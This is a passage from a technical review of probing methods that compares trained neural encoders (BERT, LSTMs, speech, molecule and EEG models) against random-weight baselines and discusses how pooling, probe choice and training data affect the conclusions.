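Averaging is not enough to explain it. Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one of the listed words, and each word has a random vector of length 1 with 768 numbers. The average has a dot product of about 1/20, or 0.05, with the listed word's own vector. The other 19 words typically change this by only

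√19 / (20 × √768) ≈ 0.008

Comparing the average with the vectors of all 1,000 listed words would therefore usually pick out the right one.

In principle, the attention step doesn't prevent a linear probe from doing this either. c contributes the same amount to every sentence, so the probe's constant can cancel it. A random square matrix is almost certainly invertible, so the probe's weights can absorb A, just as they can absorb a random rotation. The rescaling and the feed-forward network that follow complicate this, but they don't obviously erase the information about the words.

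The small size of Am is a more likely cause, because it makes the probe harder to train. A probe on Am needs weights more than three times as large to match the scores of a probe on mean-pooled vectors, and this raises the usual penalty on squared weights more than tenfold. A fixed penalty also limited the performance of the random vision transformers of Kutluozen and colleagues.

The scale of the random weights also matters, but Jawahar and colleagues do not report it. Chi and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.02. Xavier initialisation, a common choice, gives 0.036 for a 768-by-768 matrix, which raises the 0.094 in Chi and colleagues' formula to 1. Am would then be about as large as m, and attention would be less even.

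Word content is also unusually hard to probe, with only 100 training sentences per word, compared with almost 17,000 per range of sentence lengths. For this task alone, Conneau and colleagues reported results from a linear probe instead of one with a hidden layer, because the linear probe did consistently better. A search over probe settings that works well for the other tasks may fail on this one.

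The random [CLS] vector probably does contain information about the words, but they change the vector too little for the probe to learn to use it. This is an inference that Jawahar and colleagues did not test. A direct test would subtract each dimension's average from the random [CLS] vectors, divide by its standard deviation and retrain the probe. This would remove the part shared by all the vectors and enlarge the differences between them without adding information. Mean pooling the same random BERT would show how much of the problem comes from using [CLS].

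The trained model's [CLS] vector scores only 24.9 per cent on word content at layer 1 but 65.0 per cent at layer 2. This suggests that the first layer's [CLS] vector is a poor source of information about individual words even after training.

Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues (2019) found some evidence in *Neural Language Priors* that random attention does not by itself remove information about the words. They passed pretrained word vectors through two random attention layers with residual connections and took the maximum over tokens. On identifying question types, this scored 84.9 per cent, compared with 81.5 for pooling the word vectors directly. A random projection without attention scored 88.5.

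Random attention scored lower than the random projection on all eight of their tasks, by four points on average. Enguehard and colleagues find this unsurprising because random attention mixes the words arbitrarily. Adding position information made little difference. These encoders kept trained word vectors and pooled over every token, so the results don't show what happened in the random BERT. But they make it unlikely that attention alone removes all word information.

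### The effect of pooling in speech models

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared trained and random networks both with and without pooling. They studied three models that take recorded speech as input:

- a transformer with 12 layers, trained to transcribe speech
- a recurrent network trained to match spoken captions with pictures
- a recurrent network of similar design, trained to transcribe the captions

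The study tested how well each layer represents phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The local probe is a linear classifier that takes the vector at one moment and predicts which phoneme the speaker is uttering. The global probe takes one pooled vector for the whole utterance and predicts which phonemes occur anywhere in it. The pooled vector is either the mean or a weighted average with weights learned for the task. Each probe was scored by how much it reduced the error relative to always giving the most common answer.

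They also used representational similarity analysis, which doesn't train a classifier. It measures how similar pairs of vectors are and checks whether the same pairs are similar in their phonemes. The local version compares single moments and asks whether they share a phoneme. The global version compares whole utterances using

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer utterance)

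where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one phoneme. It therefore takes account of the order of the phonemes, which the global probe ignores.

In both recurrent networks, the local probe scored almost as well on random weights as on trained ones at every layer. But from the first recurrent layer onwards, the global probe's scores on trained and random networks diverged, and global similarity analysis also showed a clear difference. Chrupała and colleagues write that if they had used only the local probe, they would have concluded that learning has "only a weak effect" on how recurrent models encode phonology.

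They attribute the strong local baseline partly to the mixing of neighbouring inputs, which Zhang and Bowman had already seen in untrained LSTMs. Each layer also recombines the features of the layer below, and both effects can help a linear classifier. Local scores therefore rose with depth in the random recurrent networks, but they stayed flat in the random transformer because its attention mixes the whole utterance at once and does not favour nearby sounds. The local probe did separate the trained transformer from the random one.

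Pooling removes this advantage from the random recurrent networks. According to Chrupała and colleagues, the networks' vectors average out to around zero and become uninformative. If the vectors at different moments varied independently around zero, an average over 100 moments would be a tenth as large as a single vector.

The similarity analysis makes it less likely that the global probe did poorly only because the averages were small. That explanation was possible because a small average can still contain information, as the [CLS] example shows. But cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, and correlation ignores how widely the similarities are spread. With mean pooling, the analysis also has no weights to train, yet it still clearly separated trained from random networks.

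In the caption-matching model, similar utterances might have similar vectors only because they describe similar pictures. When the researchers controlled for picture similarity, the vectors in the top recurrent layers still helped to predict phoneme similarity.

The local and global probes have different tasks, so pooling alone does not explain the contrast between them. Naming the current phoneme mostly requires information about a single moment, while listing all the phonemes in an utterance requires information that remains after averaging. The LSTM comparison avoids this problem because the task stays the same.

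The two studies also show that there is no standard correction for pooling. In the untrained LSTM, pooling over all the words gave a word-content baseline 45 points higher than using the last state did. In the speech networks, pooling made the random versions look much worse relative to the trained ones. Chrupała and colleagues recommend running every analysis on random networks and using both pooled and local analyses. They found learned pooling more erratic than the mean, and harder to train.

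### Random token vectors that nearly match BERT

Processing the vectors before, during or after pooling can also change the random baseline. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius tested ways of combining token vectors and adjusting the results, on BERT and on several simpler models. One of these models has no encoder and gives each token a random vector. The adjustments raised its sentence-similarity scores almost to those of BERT-derived vectors.

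The random vectors can do this because their averages reveal how many words two sentences share. If the vectors have length 1 and no word occurs twice in a sentence, the cosine between two averages is approximately

k / √(n₁n₂)

where k is the number of shared words and n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the sentences. "The dog chased a cat" and "The dog chased a bird" share four of their five words, so their cosine is about 0.8. "The dog chased a cat" and "The man fed a bird" share only "the" and "a", but still get 0.4.

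One established method that Stankevičius and Lukoševičius review gives common words less weight. If "the" and "a" have a weight of 0.1 and every other word has a weight of 1, the cosines become 0.67 and 0.01. The weighted average separates the two pairs much better, although the word vectors are still random. Human similarity ratings presumably correlate with shared content words well enough for the weighting to raise the score.

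The near-tie is on sentence similarity, so random vectors may not match BERT on tasks where the words alone are not enough. But it does show that a researcher has to adjust both sets of vectors before comparing them. Wu and Zhao's results show that unadjusted BERT vectors do poorly on sentence similarity, so comparing them with adjusted random vectors would make training look useless. Adjusting only BERT's vectors would exaggerate the benefit of training.

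### A random baseline for each pooling rule

Every pooling rule needs its own random baseline, so comparing two rules requires four scores, from the trained and random encoders under each rule. Using the baseline from a different rule can reverse a result. On word content, the translation-trained LSTM with max pooling scores 30.5 points below the random baseline for max pooling, but 14.5 points above the random baseline for the last state.

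Mohebbi and colleagues report 89 per cent on tense for the top layer of trained BERT with mean pooling, while Jawahar and colleagues report 61.8 per cent for random BERT with the [CLS] vector. The 27-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the pooling rule also differs. A mean-pooled random BERT might score much higher.

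## Which probing findings hold up against an untrained encoder

Probes for syntax show some of the largest gaps between trained and random encoders. The gaps are small or absent for chemical properties of molecules, for several uses of brain recordings, and for sentiment in Méloux and colleagues' comparison of BERT with random models. A large gap can still be misleading, because the random encoder may be an unusually weak baseline or training may have taught the encoder something other than the property being studied.

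### Dependency trees without a trained probe

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. In "The dog barked", the head of "The" is "dog" and the head of "dog" is "barked". Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, recover such trees from BERT without training a probe. They hide word i and record the vector that BERT computes at its position. They then hide word j as well and record the vector at position i again. The distance between the two vectors measures how much word j influences BERT's guess about word i:

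f(i, j) = ‖hᵢ(i hidden) − hᵢ(i and j hidden)‖

After doing this for every pair of words, they use a parsing algorithm to find the tree with the strongest links. They give the algorithm the root word for both BERT and the baselines. The table shows the percentage of words that each method attaches to the right head. WSJ10 is a set of short news sentences, and PUD is a second test set.

| Method | WSJ10 | PUD |
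|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Random BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Attach every word to the next one | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Attach every word to the previous one | 20.6 | 10.7 |

BERT beats random BERT by 41.7 points on WSJ10 and 31.5 on PUD, but BERT beats the rule of attaching every word to the next one by only 9.1 and 6.7 points. Random BERT is a poor baseline here because it does worse than even attaching every word to the previous one.

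Near-even attention probably explains the low score. If every token receives almost the same average of the sentence, hiding word j shifts all the other vectors by similar amounts, however far away they are. The algorithm then can't use the influences to favour nearby words, which are often the right choice in English. The method also has no trained probe that could make up for this by learning from labelled trees. Most of the gap could therefore come from BERT having learned that nearby words matter. Wu and colleagues conclude that the dependencies BERT has learned are mostly simple and local.

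BERT's lead over the next-word rule on PUD grows from 6.7 points to 12.2 if we ignore the direction of the links, with BERT scoring 52.1 per cent and the rule 39.9. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the method makes "on" the head of "on Sunday", while the official annotation chooses "Sunday", and linguists have defended both choices. BERT's influences seem to reflect some grammar beyond word distance, but much less than the comparison with random weights suggests.

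### Stronger random baselines for syntax

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) has a tougher control. Their probe learns a table of weights B for which the squared distance

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

is close to the number of links between words i and j in the dependency tree. Joining up the words with the smallest predicted distances then gives a tree. Their control is a block-random ELMo.

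When link direction is ignored, the probe recovers 59.8 per cent of the links from the block-random encoder and 77.0 per cent from ELMo's first trained layer. Linking neighbouring words recovers 48.9 per cent. The 17-point gap between the two encoders is less than half the gap on WSJ10, but it is better evidence because the random encoder beats the neighbour rule and both probes learned from the same labelled trees.

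Speech models also show large gaps between trained and untrained encoders. *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (Dugonjić, Pupier et al., 2024) probed a 24-layer model trained on 7,000 hours of spoken French. The model produces a vector for each short slice of sound. A linear probe took the average of these vectors over each word and predicted either the word's part of speech or how many places away its head was, where a label of +3 means that the head is three words later.

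Part-of-speech accuracy peaks at 65.5 per cent in layer 15 of the trained model, while a version with random weights averages about 24 per cent and hardly varies between layers. Accuracy on the position of the head peaks at 52 per cent in layer 14 of the trained model, while the random-weight version averages 35 per cent.

In text, by contrast, Zhang and Bowman's untrained network reached 93.7 per cent on part of speech. The results probably differ because a text encoder receives the same vector each time a word occurs, whereas a spoken word sounds different each time. A probe on a random speech encoder therefore can't easily recognise words and match them to their usual tags. Much of the 41-point gap may come from the trained model having learned to recognise words rather than grammar. A useful extra baseline would be the accuracy of giving each word in the transcript its most common tag.

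The result for heads is also uncertain. Most heads are close to their dependents, so always guessing a common position could explain much of the random model's 35 per cent. Dugonjić and colleagues find that the trained model does best on these common positions. In its last layers, its accuracy drops to that of the random model, so whether the finding holds depends on the layer.

### Testing on items the probe cannot recall

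The gap should be wider on the test items left after Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed those that a probe could solve by recall. These items come from edge-probing datasets, in which the probe labels a word, a phrase, or a pair of words or phrases. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes on the remaining items.

| Task | BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 79.7 | 25.9 |
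| Named entities | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 69.4 | 32.6 |
| Semantic role | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Whether two words are linked, web text | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| Whether two words are linked, news | 64.5 | 63.1 |

On part of speech, the gap between the trained and random encoders is 54 points after filtering. On the full test set it was about 31 points, calculated from the reported percentage drops. The filter widens the gap by removing the items on which a random encoder does best, which leaves only unfamiliar and ambiguous words. These are the words that matter for a claim about grammar, because a probe cannot label them just by recognizing the word.

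The small gaps in the last two rows are surprising, because whether one word depends on another is a question about syntax. The trained encoder leads by less than four points, and with RoBERTa on the news data, the random encoder is slightly ahead.

Pooling probably explains part of this. For tasks that involve two words, Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the two words' vectors. A linear probe then scores the pair as the average of its scores for each word, so it cannot detect whether the two belong together. It can still often identify the relation between two linked words, because their parts of speech are a strong clue. For example, an article linked to a noun nearly always has the same relation to it. But in a sentence with two articles and two nouns, the probe has no direct way to match each article with its noun.

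A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two words' features. It raises accuracy on the web text to 79.3 per cent for BERT and 72.7 per cent for random BERT. On the news data, it widens the gap between them from 1.3 points to 6.7. The earlier gap was therefore small partly because of the choice of pooling rule and probe, although random BERT remains close even with the larger probe.

### A network that designs molecules

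SynFlowNet builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Training rewards it for molecules with a high drug-likeness score, which a standard formula calculates from their properties. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) pooled SynFlowNet's atom vectors into one vector for each of 32,054 molecules. They trained linear probes on these vectors to predict drug-likeness and ten other properties, then did the same with an untrained network.

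The probe for drug-likeness had an R² of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. The difference is well within the variation between probe runs. The largest gain from training was 0.036, for the molecule's flexibility. The untrained network scored very slightly higher on size and weight.

The probe predicts size with an R² of 0.996 on the trained network, which leaves little room for improvement. There is much more room for drug-likeness, the property that training rewarded. A probe on standard chemical descriptors, with no network, reaches 0.612. The drug-likeness score depends nonlinearly on these descriptors, so a linear probe can't fully reproduce it. Training did not produce vectors that made the score easier to calculate, though it could have.

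The network did learn something, since after training it generates molecules with high scores, which the untrained version cannot do. This requires choosing good next steps, which none of the eleven probes tests.

A S and colleagues ran a harder test in which no test molecule shared its core structure with a training molecule. The descriptors' R² on drug-likeness fell to 0.568, while the trained network's stayed at about 0.587. The researchers did not try the untrained network on this split, so the trained network's lead over the descriptors may not come from training. They also used only one random network. Because the trained weights no longer exist, other researchers can reanalyse the saved vectors but can't try another layer or pooling rule.

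### Brain recordings

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* evaluates five public EEG models and one built by the researchers. The researchers averaged the token vectors at each layer, trained a linear probe on the averages, and chose the layer using separate validation data. They also trained the same kind of probe on band power, the signal strength in five frequency ranges at each electrode, which requires no encoder.

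Scores in the table run from the worst model to the best. The tasks use different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The last column shows the number of models for which random weights equalled or beat pretraining.

| Task | Chance | Band power | Pretrained | Random | Random equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-related potentials | 0.5 | 0.589–0.594 | 0.588–0.795 | 0.568–0.763 | 1 of 6 |
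| Sleep stages | 0.2 | 0.511–0.520 | 0.366–0.596 | 0.360–0.601 | 3 of 6 |
| Emotions | 0.125 | 0.177–0.190 | 0.147–0.168 | 0.136–0.174 | 3 of 6 |
| Imagined movements | 0.25 | 0.514–0.516 | 0.278–0.370 | 0.288–0.379 | 2 of 5 |

Pretraining helps most consistently with event-related potentials, which are brief responses to a stimulus. Five of the six models gain between 0.032 and 0.065 over their random versions. On emotions and imagined movements, band power beats every pretrained model, so the small gap between pretrained and random weights is only part of the problem. On sleep, CBraMod gains the most, 0.135, and its random version is the weakest among the public models.

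The smaller gaps are hard to interpret because two draws of the same random model differed by 0.030 on average, and 9 of the 23 gaps behind the table are no larger than that. The 0.030 average comes from a check on three other datasets. The largest difference between draws was for the LaBraM model on recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, where one draw scored 0.857 and the other 0.741.

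Architecture sometimes matters more than pretraining. With random weights, the researchers' own model scores 0.763 on event-related potentials, higher than four of the five pretrained public models and close to the best, which scores 0.768. A programming error makes the first layer of the researchers' model block nearly everything except very slow signals, and event-related potentials are relatively slow.

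In the same model, an early layer scores higher than the output layer even without pretraining. On a dataset of imagined movements, its lead is 0.202 with pretrained weights and 0.183 with random weights, so the claim that pretraining put the useful information in that layer fails the random control.

Mean pooling does not seem to hide the benefits of pretraining. The researchers replaced it with pooling that learns attention weights for two models on three datasets, and scores fell in all six cases. The mismatch between the pretraining and test data might matter more. CBraMod, for instance, was pretrained on 30-second recordings but tested on 5-second ones.

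A frozen probe can also miss what pretraining contributed. On the imagined-movement dataset just mentioned, a frozen probe on CBraMod scored 0.545 with pretrained weights and 0.514 with random ones. After fine-tuning, the gap grew to 0.237. This gain was an exception, since only 5 of 30 gains after fine-tuning were more than twice their variation between runs.

### What models learn from shuffled sentences

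Syntax probes often score higher on trained encoders than on random ones, but encoders learn many things in training, including which words have similar meanings, which ones tend to occur together and how words are usually ordered. Any of these could explain the gap, and only word order has much to do with syntax.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tried to separate them by changing the training data and keeping the architecture and training procedure fixed. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia in several versions:

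- the normal text
- the same sentences with runs of up to four words kept together and everything else shuffled
- the same sentences with all the words shuffled
- words drawn at random according to how common they are, so that even the words in a sentence have no connection

The table gives percentage scores for trained and untrained encoders on several tests. All scores except those in the last row come from trained probes. The dependency probe has hidden layers and was trained on web text.

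| Test | Normal text | Four-word runs kept | All words shuffled | Words drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency links | 80.4 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Tense | 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Top constituents | 78.3 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Bigram shift | 81.8 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Coordination inversion | 70.9 | 61.3 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| Verb agreement, no trained probe | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

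The model trained on four-word runs comes within 2.4 points of the normal model on dependency links, although it rarely saw a complete sentence in the right order. Shuffling every word lowers the score by about 11 points. The model trained on words drawn at random scores higher than the fully shuffled one, which suggests that the probe learns a good deal of parsing by itself. The fully shuffled model's score varies widely between training runs.

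For each task, we can divide the benefit of normal text over random words into a part due to word order and a part due to which words occur together:

normal − random words = (normal − shuffled) + (shuffled − random words)

The normal model beats the random baseline by 19.4 points on tense, 16.7 on top constituents and 24.4 on bigram shift. Word order contributes none of the gain on tense, 7.3 points on top constituents and 23.4 on bigram shift. A researcher who compared only the normal model with the random baseline might credit the whole gain on all three tasks to grammar.

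The verb-agreement test has no trained probe. It hides a verb and checks whether the model gives the right form, singular or plural, a higher probability than the wrong one. All the sentences have at least one other noun between the subject and the verb. The normal model is right 91.2 per cent of the time. The model trained on four-word runs, which nearly matched it on dependency links, is right 66.9 per cent of the time. On a second set of sentences, the gap between the two models is 17 points. On a third, there is almost no difference, but scores vary greatly between training runs.

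Sinha and colleagues argue that models like RoBERTa succeed mainly by learning which words occur together, and that earlier work overstated how much syntax they learn. Their agreement results suggest the narrower conclusion that normal pretraining teaches something about word order that pretraining on shuffled text does not, and that the dependency probe is bad at detecting it. High scores on that probe are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned syntax, but BERT-style models may still have learned some.

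The shuffled models may still have had access to word order. Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length could have been shuffled the same way, which a model might learn to undo. When they varied the seed, most scores after fine-tuning changed little, but they did not repeat the probing experiments. They also shuffled whole words before tokenization, so if the tokenizer split a rare word, its pieces stayed together and in order, and the model could learn something about neighbouring positions.

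They report results for a RoBERTa with random weights only after fine-tuning. In one of the tasks, PAWS, a model must decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning. The normal model scores 94.5 per cent, the one pretrained on fully shuffled text 89.7 and the random one 56.6. The shuffled model therefore beats random weights by 33 points on a task that depends on word order, which it evidently learned about during fine-tuning, because its score falls to 73.3 when the fine-tuning sentences are shuffled too. Pretraining improved its score without teaching it the ability that the task is supposed to test.

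### When the gap should be small

Training may add little when the target is already readable from the input, which would explain many of these results. A target is best called readable if a simple probe can predict it from basic features of the input, without an encoder. It isn't enough for the input to determine the target, because that is true of every target here, including a sentence's syntax and a molecule's drug-likeness.

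Band power provides such a measure for the EEG models. Five of the datasets use the same score, AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average gaps below come from the published scores for all six models.

| Task | Band power | Average gap from pretraining | Random equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-related potentials | 0.589–0.594 | +0.033 | 1 of 6 |
| Slowing of brain activity | 0.645–0.690 | +0.067 | 1 of 6 |
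| Imagined movements | 0.733–0.743 | +0.007 | 2 of 6 |
| Abnormal recordings | 0.853–0.855 | +0.020 | 4 of 6 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.951–0.985 | +0.027 | 1 of 6 |

The two tasks with the lowest band-power scores have the largest average gaps, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the other three, Alzheimer's disease has the largest gap, although the hypothesis predicts the smallest. Its test set has recordings from only four people, so chance could explain this exception. The largest gap overall, for slowing, could also be inflated, because some models may have been pretrained on that data. With only five tasks and this much noise, the results offer only mild support for the hypothesis.

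In emotion recognition, the gap between pretrained and untrained encoders is small because every model scores only slightly above chance. Band power does only a little better, so the target is barely readable from basic features, and pretraining hasn't made it readable either. A gap near zero therefore means something different here than when both scores are high.

Perturbed Masking contradicts the hypothesis in the other direction. Attaching each word to the next one gets nearly half the heads right on WSJ10, so the target is fairly readable from word positions alone. Yet random BERT scores only 16.9 per cent. Its vectors contain information about position, but the method has no trained probe that could learn to use it. A readable target leads to a small gap only if the random encoder preserves the relevant features and the probe can learn from them. The pairs of linked words in the edge-probing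 data are another exception, because averaging two vectors and using a linear probe limited the trained encoder as well as the random one.

The same control produces different results in two studies outside probing, and the hypothesis fits both well. Heap and colleagues' random language models could match trained ones on interpretability scores with features tied to a few particular tokens, which can be read directly from the input. When the researchers gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell close to chance. *The Signs Were Always There* tests for groups of related words, such as animals or emotions, which random embeddings do not bring together. It detects all 175 groups in trained versions of Gemma and Qwen but few or none in random copies. An automatic search for new groups found only one in the three random models, and it contained seemingly unrelated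 words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".
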